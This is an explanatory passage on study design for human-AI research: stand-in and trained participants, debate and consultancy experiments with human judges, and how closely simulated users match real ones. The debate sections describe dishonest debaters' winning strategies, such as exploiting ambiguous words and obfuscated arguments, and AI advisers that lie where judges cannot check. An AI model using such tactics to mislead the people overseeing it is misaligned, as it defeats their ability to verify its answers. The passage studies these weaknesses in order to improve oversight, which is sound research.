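The people a study most needs may be impossible to recruit or cost too much. Seven of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees were at least partly about misuse by attackers. Real attackers don't volunteer, so researchers used stand-ins such as students and professionals, who have different motives and face different constraints. One interviewee recruited law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive.

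Stand-ins with the right skill can still give a misleading estimate of how much a tool helps its intended users. Law students may gain more from a chatbot than lawyers do because they know less, or gain less because they can't spot its mistakes. Guessing which is risky, since neither experience nor skill reliably predicted the benefit in the radiology results. Having a small group of lawyers do the same tasks would at least show whether their results are wildly different, even if the group were too small to measure the difference well.

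Crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online, are easier to recruit, but they probably use computers and chatbots more than most people. Suppose a chatbot adds 20 points for people who are good at using it and 5 points for everyone else. If 80% of crowd workers are good at it but only 30% of the public are, the average gain is 17 points for crowd workers and 9.5 for the public. Researchers who measured this skill beforehand can correct the estimate by weighting skilled and unskilled users to match the public. The correction fails if crowd workers also differ in ways that nobody measured, or if some kinds of people are missing from the sample. METR thinks its second trial probably missed the most active users of AI, who may be the most interesting group.

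Participants' effort and ability are harder to check when some of them have AI, because a chatbot's help can hide a lack of either, as it did in Liu's first fractions experiment. Researchers can avoid this by screening everyone before random assignment, when nobody has access to AI.

Skill with AI can also distort the comparison within a study. Suppose a study randomly divides 40 people, 20 of them experienced with chatbots, into two groups of 20. About one time in nine, one group will get 13 or more of the experienced people. If experienced people score 30 points higher, a split of 13 to 7 creates a 9-point difference between the groups before the chatbot has any effect. *Stratified randomisation* prevents this by assigning experienced and inexperienced people separately, so that each group gets ten of each. It matters less in large studies, where random assignment usually splits experienced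 people more evenly.

### Typical users or well-trained ones

Researchers disagree about how skilled participants should be. One of the Active Site trial's senior authors, writing for METR, points out that a trial measures the model's capability together with people's ability to use it. Participants may be slow to learn, and outside developers may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. A trial of novices could therefore underestimate what people will eventually do with the same model. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and suggest giving participants more training in future studies.

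The case for studying typical users is that they are the people who will use the system. Results from trained participants describe a population that may never exist, because people don't become trained just by using a system. The Bing Copilot users whom Hicke and Tomlinson followed for six months barely changed. It is also uncertain how much training would help, since familiarity with AI tools didn't predict which radiologists benefited.

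A trial can include both typical and trained users by comparing three groups, one without AI, one with AI, and one with AI and thorough training. The training should use unrelated examples, so that it teaches people to use the system without teaching them the task. If 10% succeed without AI, 15% with it, and 30% with AI and training, typical users gain 5 percentage points and trained users gain 20. Effective training also allows a much smaller trial, since detecting the 20-point gain takes about 60 people per group and detecting the 5-point gain takes about 680.

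Which users to study should depend on the decision the study will inform. For medical advice, the typical user matters most, and few patients will get training before they consult a chatbot. For misuse, a single capable person may be enough to cause a disaster, so the average novice is the wrong person to study. If well-trained people gain little from a model in a study with enough statistical power, untrained people will probably gain little too. But a null result from ordinary novices doesn't show that skilled users would gain little, so it is weak grounds for releasing a model that could be dangerous when skilled people use it.

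## Experiments with human judges and debaters

Average participants can be the wrong people to study in debate experiments too, because the danger comes from skilled liars. If some way of lying beats honest argument, AI systems trained to win debates will tend to find it, even if very few people would think of it. Whether debate is safe therefore depends on the best available strategies, but in an experiment researchers see only the strategies its participants used.

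Let *P*(*h*, *d*) be the chance that the judge picks the true answer when the honest debater uses strategy *h* and the dishonest debater uses strategy *d*. The safety claim is that

max over *h* of [min over *d* of *P*(*h*, *d*)]

is well above 50%. In words, the honest debater has a strategy that usually wins, whatever the dishonest debater does. An experiment instead estimates the average of *P*(*h*, *d*) over the pairs of strategies that met in it.

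Suppose honest debaters beat ordinary lies 80% of the time, but one liar in 20 has found a trick that honest debaters beat only 30% of the time. Honest debaters then win 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 30% = 77.5% of debates on average. But AI debaters trained to win would all learn the trick, and the judge would then pick the truth only 30% of the time. An experiment with 12 liars has a 54% chance of including nobody who knows the trick. The average can also underestimate how often trained honest debaters would win, because the honest debaters in the experiment may lack practice.

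### People in place of AI debaters

In 2019, when AI systems couldn't hold a serious debate in ordinary language, Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposed experiments in which people would play the judge and both debaters. Each experiment would test whether the winning strategy is honest for that task and that judge.

Irving and Askell warned that randomly chosen debaters could make honesty look like a stronger strategy than it is, because more practised debaters might learn to lie successfully. They suggested training debaters, letting them practise against each other and keeping those who win most often. Even then, there could be a better strategy that nobody has found. Experts are a particular concern because many have practised explaining the truth but not building a consistent false story.

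They also listed conditions for a good task:

| Condition | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The experimenters know the true answer | Nobody can score the verdict |
| The false answer is plausible | Honest debaters win however poor the judge is |
| The debaters know more than the judge | The judge could answer without them |
| A full proof is too long for the debate | One debater can settle the question alone |
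| The judge can check some facts | Either side can claim anything |
| Nothing in the liar's manner gives her away | Honest debaters win through cues that an AI wouldn't show |
| There are enough questions, judges and debaters | Chance could explain the result |

Ideally, the tasks would also resemble real problems, and some would test known biases. These conditions conflict. For example, realistic questions often lack an answer that everyone accepts.

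In one early trial, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was. The judge couldn't see the photograph, but at the end each debater could reveal a single pixel. Honest debaters usually won by narrowing the disagreement to a smaller and smaller area until one pixel would expose the lie. Irving and Askell doubted that this result would carry over to AI, because a judge could ask both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, and people find it hard to invent details that fast.

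They also tried informal debates between experts in theoretical computer science. One debate was about whether the complexity classes P and BPP are probably equal, which roughly means that making random choices gives computers no large advantage. To hide the liar's tone of voice and hesitations, the debaters wrote a transcript with little input from the judge, and other laypeople read it afterwards. Even the layperson who was present picked the liar, because of a misunderstanding about the question. It would have been easy to correct, but the honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking.

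In a second debate, about quantum computers, a judge asked questions throughout. That judge and everyone who later read the transcript identified the honest debater. The two debates show that finished transcripts hide the liar's manner but also prevent debaters from correcting the judge's misunderstandings. Because the debates were on different questions, they can't measure how much a judge's questions help.

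Irving and Askell suspected that debate might work only for judges above some threshold of ability. A good judge would use the arguments to correct her biases, but debaters would win over a poor judge by appealing to her biases. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found such a threshold with language models as judges, but this does not establish where people fall relative to it.

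### Looking for lies that win

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes work by an OpenAI team in the second half of 2019. The team wanted rules that would let people get correct answers from experts without being experts themselves. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports more results from tests with human judges and debaters. Some of the people who helped develop the rules also took part in many debates, alongside paid contractors.

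The main results of this work are ways of cheating and rule changes that prevent them, so they bear directly on the best strategy. One lie that works reliably is enough to show that a set of rules is unsafe, but however often honest debaters win, a better liar might have beaten them.

One way for a debater to cheat was to exploit an ambiguous word. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are five prime numbers between 0 and 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She splits this into two claims, that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If her opponent challenges the first claim, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he challenges the second, she lists 5 and 7. Each answer is defensible on some reading of "between", but together they count 5 twice.

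The team's remedy was *cross-examination*, in which a debater questions an earlier version of the opponent and quotes the answer. With an AI debater, researchers can return to a saved point before the challenge and ask whether the first range includes 5. The earlier version doesn't know which claim the other debater will attack, so it can't choose the more convenient definition.

A person can't return to an earlier state of mind, so a human debater who has heard the challenge will remember it when she answers. An experimenter could instead question a teammate kept in another room, but he may have understood the word differently, so a contradiction wouldn't prove that anyone lied. Experiments with human debaters can therefore test only an approximation of this rule.

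Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, which are long, complicated arguments containing a mistake that neither debater can find. Suppose a dishonest debater presents such an argument with 100 steps, and the honest debater knows that the conclusion is false because she solved the problem another way. The rules let her challenge one step, so if she has to pick at random, she has a 1% chance of choosing the faulty one. Otherwise the judge checks a sound step and sides with the dishonest debater. The judge can't reject every long argument that might contain a hidden mistake, because many correct arguments look the same. Carro and colleagues cite later theoretical work that tries to limit the problem.

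Researchers who search for winning lies should then use new judges to measure how well those lies work. Suppose 20 lies each fool 30% of judges. If ten judges see each lie, there is a 62% chance that the most successful one fools six or more of its ten, which would make it look at least twice as effective as it is.

### Debates about a text the judge hasn't read

Parrish and colleagues ran two experiments in 2022 with hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. People who knew a text wrote arguments for a correct answer and an incorrect one, and judges who hadn't read the full text chose between them. Judges were no more accurate with one argument for each side than with no arguments, but giving them selected passages from the text did help. In the second experiment, adding a round of counterarguments made no difference. Judges could apparently use evidence, but short arguments for both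 sides may have cancelled each other out.

Michael and colleagues tested debate under more favorable conditions in 2023. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, they hired half of New York University's debate team. Debaters could quote from the story under discussion, and the system verified the quotations. The judge saw only the arguments and quotations, but could respond between rounds. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single expert argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies.

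These experiments differ in the debaters' practice, the length of the exchange, the judge's role and the baseline, so the better result in 2023 can't be traced to any one of them. The debaters and judges also came from one small group and took part repeatedly, so the number of debates overstates how much evidence there is about people in general. And because the judges gained experience during the experiment, beginners' accuracy may differ from theirs.

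Debate's advantage over consultancy may grow as debaters and consultants become more skilled. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that many of the judges' errors in the human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues put the share at 52%, and attributed 46% of the errors in debates to mistakes by the honest debater. Practice should reduce honest debaters' mistakes, but it should also make consultants better at hiding evidence. This prediction is based on reading transcripts, and it doesn't rule out new kinds of lies.

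Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters on similar questions, and human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help. The judges in these studies mainly lacked *information*, and they could understand the right sentence from the story once a debater showed it to them. When the AI is far more capable than the judge, she may lack the *skill* to follow the argument even if she has all the information. Success with hidden stories is much weaker evidence that debate would work in that case.

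### A test in which the lies were too weak

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt to test a gap in skill. Judges who couldn't program saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output was real. They could search the web. AI models played the debaters and the consultant, and the researchers picked at random which output the consultant defended.

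Five judges took part in each of two pilots, and each completed two debates and two consultancies per pilot.

| Pilot | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Easier problems, GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Harder problems, Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Ten verdicts per protocol are far too few to show that consultancy is better. If the protocols were equally good, both errors in the first pilot would fall under the same protocol 47% of the time. Both errors were also on the same question.

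The larger problem was that the models were bad at lying. One tried to defend a wrong output by appealing to the program's "metaphorical" meaning. Claude 3 Opus refused to help when its instructions hinted at misleading the judge, and on easy problems it sometimes switched to the correct side. The models refused less often on harder problems, but then the honest models made mistakes too. In the second pilot, judges gave the correct answer an average probability of 87.5% when the consultant argued against it, and only 65.6% when the consultant argued for it.

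The postmortem concludes that the setting was invalid and the result doesn't count against debate. That seems right, because the task failed Irving and Askell's condition that false answers be plausible. But if researchers apply this check by keeping only the tasks on which consultancy did badly in a pilot, it will have done badly on some of those by chance, and debate will look better than it is. They can avoid this by using the pilot only to choose tasks and then collecting new results for both protocols.

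### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman and colleagues (2025) studied claims about Covid-19 and climate change, on which many judges already had strong views. They recruited people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs. Each judge evaluated claims by talking either to two AI advisers who argued opposite sides (debate) or to one adviser (consultancy). Debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points. Judges with mainstream beliefs gained up to 15.2 points on the Covid-19 claims, while sceptical judges gained 4.7.

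This is encouraging evidence that debate doesn't just harden people's views. But the topics were familiar, so accuracy may have depended more on judges' willingness to reconsider than on following an argument beyond their ability. The difference between the two groups of judges is an interaction effect, so it is less certain than the overall benefit.

In the most recent experiments in this line of work, from October 2026, Carro and colleagues chose less familiar topics, such as exascale computing and mirror-image molecules. Each judge saw only one debate, so that it couldn't affect her judgment of another. Before reading it, she chose between a true and a false general belief about the topic. The 45 judges who held the false belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4% accuracy on the specific question, and the 47 who held the true one improved from 61.7% to 70.2%. Unlike in Rahman's study, the judges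 who started out wrong gained more, perhaps because they had weaker opinions or more room to improve. But they still scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and neither group's gain was significant after correction for multiple tests.

The overall gain in this experiment, from 41.3% to 57.6%, is probably an overestimate. Two other versions of the experiment began the same way, with judges answering, reading a debate and answering again before any discussion. Across all three versions, the accuracy of the 324 judges rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about 10 percentage points (95% interval roughly 5 to 16).

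The comparison with consultancy is less certain. Carro and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose significantly with debate but not with consultancy, where it fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among 80 judges. That contrast alone doesn't establish a difference between the protocols. Final accuracy was 8.9 points higher in the original debate group than in the consultancy group (interval about −6 to +24). Comparing the changes in accuracy instead gives debate an advantage of about 19 points (interval 2 to 36), but part of that comes from the debate group's lower starting accuracy. Debate judges also earned more on average, about £17 an hour compared with £11 for consultancy judges.

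Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without making them more accurate. Similarly, when judges talked in groups after reading a debate, their confidence rose from 66 to 71 while their accuracy stayed at about 63%.

The AI debaters in these experiments had not been trained to beat the judges, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe the average case, not the worst case. Outside experts did not verify the statements, so some "correct" answers may be disputable.

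### An adviser who is usually right

People normally use an AI because they expect it to be right. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can find an AI's mistakes when they know it is usually correct. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They gave an answer, questioned GPT-3.5 and then answered again. The researchers had picked the questions so that the model's answer was right on three of each person's four. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which resembles a one-round debate.

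Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting the model's answer. They were right on 72 (37.5%) of the 192 questions that the model got wrong. For an overall accuracy of 71%, they must have been right on about 82% of the questions that the model got right. So they corrected 72 of the model's errors but introduced about 100 new ones.

Reading arguments for both sides didn't significantly improve overall accuracy (73% against 69%). It did help when the model was wrong, but Recchia and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs another test. They also read the 72 conversations in which a participant corrected the model. In 20, GPT-3.5 had itself switched to the right answer, and in 40 the participant drew out contradictions or pieced together useful information. Looking for contradictions would work less well against an AI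 that can keep a false story consistent.

The second experiment gave people more time and better evidence. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half also got a list of things to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. The study had 90% power to detect an improvement of about 8 points, so a large benefit is unlikely. The lists may have been the problem, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

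Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but GPT-4 may have failed on questions for which the web is also misleading. If so, people who had never seen its answer might also have drifted towards it. Testing this would require randomly assigning some people to do the same research without seeing the AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues had a group who worked without AI, but it contained only ten people, and they weren't part of the random assignment. They averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment.

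### Answering what one knows and deferring otherwise

An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) had a more hopeful result. People who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people working without it. One explanation is that they cross-examined the model and caught its errors.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggest a simpler explanation, that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. On the factual exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If questioning the model had exposed its errors, one might expect longer conversations to end in correct answers more often.

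The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions may lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern also didn't appear on questions about reading passages. But the strategy would be enough to produce the hopeful result.

Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and guesses on the rest, so she is right 65% of the time on her own. A model is right 75% of the time, both on the questions she knows and on the others. If she answers the questions she knows and defers to the model on the rest, she is right 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 82.5% of the time. That is 7.5 points better than the model, even though she hasn't evaluated any arguments.

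Her whole contribution comes from questions that she knows and the model gets wrong. Suppose a better model is right on 99% of the questions she knows and 90% of the others. It scores 92.7% alone and 93.0% with her, so she now adds only 0.3 points. She has no way to notice the remaining errors, which occur on 7% of all questions, and she would accept every lie if the model lied only about things she didn't know.

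A team that beats its AI may therefore still provide no oversight. To rule out this strategy, researchers can measure what each person knows before she sees the AI's answer, then check whether she finds the AI's errors on questions she couldn't answer alone.

### Choosing the baseline

Whether an oversight protocol looks successful depends heavily on what researchers compare it with.

| Baseline | What the comparison tests |
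|---|---|
| The judge answers alone | Whether the protocol helps the judge at all |
| Consultancy with an assigned answer, wrong half the time | Whether it protects against an adviser who may be lying |
| *Open consultancy*, in which the adviser chooses its own answer | Whether it improves on ordinary use of the AI |
| Always accepting the AI's answer | Whether the human judge adds anything |

Recchia's first experiment shows how much this matters. Participants were right 82% of the time when the AI was right and 37.5% of the time when it was wrong. If these rates stayed the same for AIs of different reliability, the results would be:

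| How often the AI is right | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy from always accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 71% | 75% |
| 95% | 80% | 95% |

The same judge looks useful in the top row and harmful in the other two. In practice, the rates would change, because people trust an adviser more if they expect it to be right. Likewise, judges in Michael's experiment were right more often with debate (84%) than with consultancy (74%), but they would have done better still by accepting every answer from an AI that is right 90% of the time. Recchia and colleagues wrote in a 2025 preprint that they knew of no published test in which a protocol with human judges beat open consultancy with a leading model.

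Always accepting the AI's answer is a demanding baseline for accuracy but a poor measure of safety, because an AI that is right 95% of the time could be lying in exactly the cases that matter. Assigned consultancy accounts for this by making the adviser argue for wrong answers, though it makes lies far more common than in ordinary use. Researchers can address both accuracy and safety by reporting accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

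These two rates also show what a protocol would reward in training. In Recchia's first experiment, participants sided with the AI's original answer 82% of the time when it was right and 62.5% of the time when it was wrong. An AI trained on their verdicts would therefore be rewarded about 20 percentage points more often for right answers than for wrong ones, but an AI that argued more persuasively for wrong answers could shrink or reverse that gap.

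In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that language model judges became more accurate when the debaters had trained to win, but found no such relationship for consultants trained to persuade. A similar experiment with human judges would measure their accuracy repeatedly as the debaters improve. A fall in accuracy would show that the debaters had found better lies, even if average accuracy over the whole experiment was still high.

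## How far simulated users resemble real ones

Experiments with human judges and users are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model in place of the person. The *fidelity* of a simulated user is how closely it reproduces real users' behaviour, judgments or outcomes. The simulated patients in Bean's study had low fidelity, since they chose the right course of action much more often than real people did. In 2026 several groups compared simulated users with real ones in more detail.

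### Building a simulated user

Researchers usually give a simulated user a goal, a persona and a stopping rule. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) summarised each of about 1,000 real chatbot conversations as a single task, such as writing a CV for an accounts job, and used these tasks as the goals. The persona was either just "a human user" or a character matched to the task, such as a woman recently diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. The simulated user could end the conversation after four turns and had to stop after ten.

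Chat models are trained to write the assistant's side of a conversation, so they can slip out of character when they simulate users. In one study, some simulated customers introduced themselves as customer service agents. In another, Liu and colleagues found that GPT models stayed in character better when the labels in the transcript were swapped, so that the chatbot's messages were marked as the user's.

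A goal can also be much more detailed. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had a language model read a recorded session between a real person and an AI agent, then write a profile of that person. One profile described a gamer who can't program, writes short casual messages, and wants an aiming overlay for a video game. He would stop once he could download the program and use it without editing any files.

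Profiles can contain mistakes. In another session, the AI agent picked two speech programs, but the profile listed both as the user's requirements. A simulated user with this profile could criticise a new agent for making a different but equally good choice.

Simulated users produce the user's messages and rate the system. A model can do the first well and the second badly. For example, it might write just like a real customer but accept work that a real customer would send back.

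### Three levels of fidelity

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues measure fidelity at three levels. In an *individual conversation*, the simulated user should keep the goal, requirements and character of the person it represents. Its messages needn't match that person's word for word, because the new system will reply differently from the old one. Across the *population*, simulated users should complain, ask questions and give up about as often as real ones do. For *rankings*, simulated users should rank competing systems in the same order as real users would.

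A simulation can be accurate at one level and inaccurate at another. Suppose half of real customers want a refund and half want an exchange. A simulation that swaps the two groups' goals would still match the overall proportions, but the customer's goal would be wrong in every conversation.

Even quite large errors can leave a ranking unchanged if they affect every system equally. If simulated users raise each system's success rate by 10 points, the order stays the same. But the errors are often unequal. In the earlier example of two medical chatbots, A asked about the decisive symptom and B didn't, so A was right 83% of the time and B 48%. If simulated patients always mention the symptom without being asked, both chatbots score 90%, and the simulation doesn't show that A is better.

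### The same shopping tasks with people and models

Much of the evidence comes from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer service requests such as exchanging a keyboard. The agent can look up and change records in a database. It passes if the database ends up in the correct state and its replies contain all the information the customer asked for. Normally a language model plays the customer.

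In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave 18 of the shopping tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person did four tasks, and most groups had about 40 people. GPT-4o was the agent throughout and also played the simulated customers.

The agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% with Americans. It succeeded 46.2%, 43.5% and 43.7% of the time with people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria, respectively, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. The differences were larger within the United States, where Seshadri and colleagues recruited white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

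| Success rate by age | 18–34 | 35–54 | 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 49.2% | 52.2% | 52.1% |
| AAVE | 41.0% | 39.9% | 33.4% |
| Gap | 8.2 points | 12.3 points | 18.7 points |

Across all ages, the rates were 50.6% and 39.4%. This 11-point gap persisted in a model that adjusted for education, experience with AI and several other factors, and accounted for each person doing four tasks. The study shows that one simulated customer can't represent both groups, but not that dialect itself caused the gap, because the groups may have differed in ways that nobody measured.

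Seshadri and colleagues also say that the gap grows with age. It is 10.5 points larger in the oldest group than in the youngest, but the oldest AAVE group had only 22 people and the margin of error on that difference is at least 16 points, so the growth could easily be chance.

The simulated customers were also more polite than people. They used words like "please" and "sorry" in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions about twice as often. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind to see who caused the failure. The agent alone caused 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. Customers caused most of the failures in conversations with people, for example through a misunderstanding. A developer who read only the simulated failures would work on the agent's mistakes and might never learn how often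 customers misunderstand it.

### Calibration error and regression to the mean

Comparing overall averages can hide errors that cancel out. Seshadri and colleagues therefore sorted the tasks into six bins by how often the agent succeeded with simulated customers, from 0% to 100%, with three tasks in each. The *calibration error* is the average gap between the simulated and human success rates, ignoring its direction:

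calibration error = Σ (share of human conversations in the bin) × |human success rate − simulated success rate|

For Americans, the two worst bins had simulated success rates of 0% and 60%. The human rates were 30.8% and 39.0%, so the simulated rate was 30.8 points too low in the first bin and 21.0 points too high in the second. These errors would largely cancel in an average that kept their signs. The calibration error over all six bins was 15.1 points. If the bins were weighted equally, the average gap was about 10 points in the other four bins, compared with 25.9 in these two.

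But the way the researchers chose the bins makes some of this error inevitable. They ran each task five times with simulated customers and put it in the 0% bin if the agent failed every time. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Some tasks therefore probably landed in that bin by chance, and the agent would have done better on them in another try with any customer, human or simulated. This is regression to the mean, which also made weak radiologists seem to gain from AI.

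The researchers used the same five simulated runs to sort the tasks and to compare with people, so the simulated rates in the comparison are exactly 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. Using a new set of runs for the comparison would have solved the problem.

We can estimate how much this matters by assuming that the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. A task with *k* successes in five runs then has an expected true rate of (*k* + 1)/7.

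| Successes in five runs | Rate used in the comparison | Expected rate in fresh runs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% | 14 points |
| 1 | 20% | 29% | 9 points |
| 2 | 40% | 43% | 3 points |
| 3 | 60% | 57% | 3 points |
| 4 | 80% | 71% | 9 points |
| 5 | 100% | 86% | 14 points |

The average gap is 8.6 points, so even simulated customers who behaved exactly like people would appear to have an expected calibration error of about 9 points. Chance would raise this to about 11, because each bin has only three tasks and the formula counts errors in both directions as positive. If most tasks nearly always succeed or nearly always fail, the total would be about 9. The reported 15.1 is therefore much weaker evidence against simulated users than it appears.

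Regression to the mean explains about 14 points of the 31-point gap in the 0% bin, but only about 3 points of the 21-point gap in the 60% bin. The remaining 18 or so points in the 60% bin may be a real difference, though they come from three tasks and 15 simulated conversations.

Another result in the paper fits this explanation. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customers to be less polite and reran the tasks, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different bin. They concluded that difficulty estimates are sensitive to the instructions. But if true success rates are evenly spread, rerunning the tasks with *identical* instructions would also move about 11. The same noise affects their attempt to improve fidelity by giving simulated customers a name and a city. Calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants and rose by 8.6 for Kenyans, but both changes could be due to chance.

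The gap between American dialects doesn't have this problem, because it compares people with people.

### Comparing 31 simulators with 451 people

A larger study avoided most of the sorting problem. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customer in τ-bench's 165 shopping and airline tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as simulated customers. They measured each task's difficulty by the agent's average success across all 31 models, so chance failures with one model could hardly change a task's bin.

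Three separate groups of people did every task, and the calibration error between these groups was 8.1 points. That is the realistic target for a simulated user, because an error of zero would mean matching people more closely than they match each other. GPT-4o came close, with an error of 9.6 points.

The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models playing customers, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one, possibly because the simulated customers were too cooperative and gave too much information too early. In one conversation, a person who wanted to return an air purifier answered a question about identity with only a name and postcode, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, replied in full sentences, explained that it didn't have the order number, and finished in three turns. In another task, when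 the agent opened the wrong booking, the person repeated bluntly that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add bags to that booking.

To summarise such differences, Zhou, Sun and colleagues built an index from 0 to 100. Four of its six parts measure behaviour, by comparing how often people and models do certain things. If *M* is the model's rate and *H* the human rate, the score is

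100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained polite words, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 100 × 30.6 / 64.3 ≈ 48. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, for a score of about 7. The other two parts are calibration error and agreement with people's ratings, both reversed so that higher is better. The index is the average of all six parts, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest on it.

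| Part of the index | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People compared with other people |
|---|---|---|
| Style (politeness, message length) | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| How much information each message gives | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Questions and expressions of doubt | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Frustration, accusations and changes of plan | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agreement on task success | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Agreement on ratings | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Average | 76.0 | 92.7 |

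Style accounts for about 7 of the 17 points between the two totals. It includes how often a message contains a long dash, which probably has little effect on whether an agent exchanges the right keyboard. Agreement on task success, which matters most for measuring an agent's ability, accounts for less than one point of that gap. For a developer who wants to know how often an agent will succeed, the component scores are more useful than the total, which makes this simulated customer look worse for that purpose than it is.

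Simulated users were clearly bad at rating the system. Zhou, Sun and colleagues looked closely at GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was close to average. On a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed, its ratings were 1.11 points higher than people's. Its answers also showed much more willingness to use the agent again. But it judged task success slightly more strictly than people did, so subtracting one constant from all its ratings wouldn't correct them.

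The benchmark's pass mark also differed from customers' judgments. Customers judged 70.6% of the failed conversations to be successes, and 33% of the passes to be failures or only partial successes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the pass mark does not capture what users care about. That is partly right, because a task can have more than one acceptable outcome. But customers can be wrong too. Although the chat displayed traces of the agent's steps, some customers may have left satisfied without noticing that the agent had changed the wrong order.

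The human data may also be less messy than real conversations. Participants played a role from written instructions, and GPT-5 screened their conversations for effort and adherence to those instructions. In a check of 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had found acceptable. If it tended to reject confused or careless participants, real users differ from simulated ones even more than the study found.

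### Realistic style and realistic behaviour

Liu and colleagues found similar differences outside customer service. Their real conversations covered 16 subjects, from nutrition to song writing, and the simulated users again gave more praise and revealed more about themselves than real users did. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 wrote 659 words when playing a generic human user and 2,102 when given a persona that matched the task. The persona gave the model more to talk about, and made its personal disclosures less like those of real users.

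Telling simulated users to behave more like people also had mixed results. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. Over 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But the model expressed doubt roughly twice as often as people did, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

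Simulators can also be trained on real users' messages. In Liu's comparison, a small model trained this way, UserLM, came closest to real users in what it asked for and how it reacted to replies. However, it had an advantage because its training data came from one of the two collections that supplied the real conversations. In the customer service study, UserLM scored only 62.0 on the index. Agents succeeded less often with it than with people, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute to its trouble following complicated instructions. A low success rate therefore isn't a sign of realism if the simulator fails to follow its instructions.

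### Ten planted faults

All these studies depend on measures of fidelity, which can be wrong. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested the measures by replaying each real session twice with the same AI agent, once with an ordinary simulated user and once with a deliberately damaged one. A good measure should give the damaged user a lower score.

They planted ten faults:

- **In individual conversations:** changing the goal, dropping the requirements, changing the writing style, switching languages, or helping the agent fix its code.
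- **Across the population:** approving broken work, stopping too early, or stating every requirement at the start.
- **In comparisons between agents:** favouring one agent, or staying dissatisfied whatever the agent does.

The researchers tested the measures from three earlier projects. Those from SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each caught six of the faults, and those from VISTA caught five. The researchers counted a fault as caught if any one measure in a set gave the faulty version a reliably lower score. This rule is generous because someone using these tools may rely on the combined score and miss a drop in a single measure.

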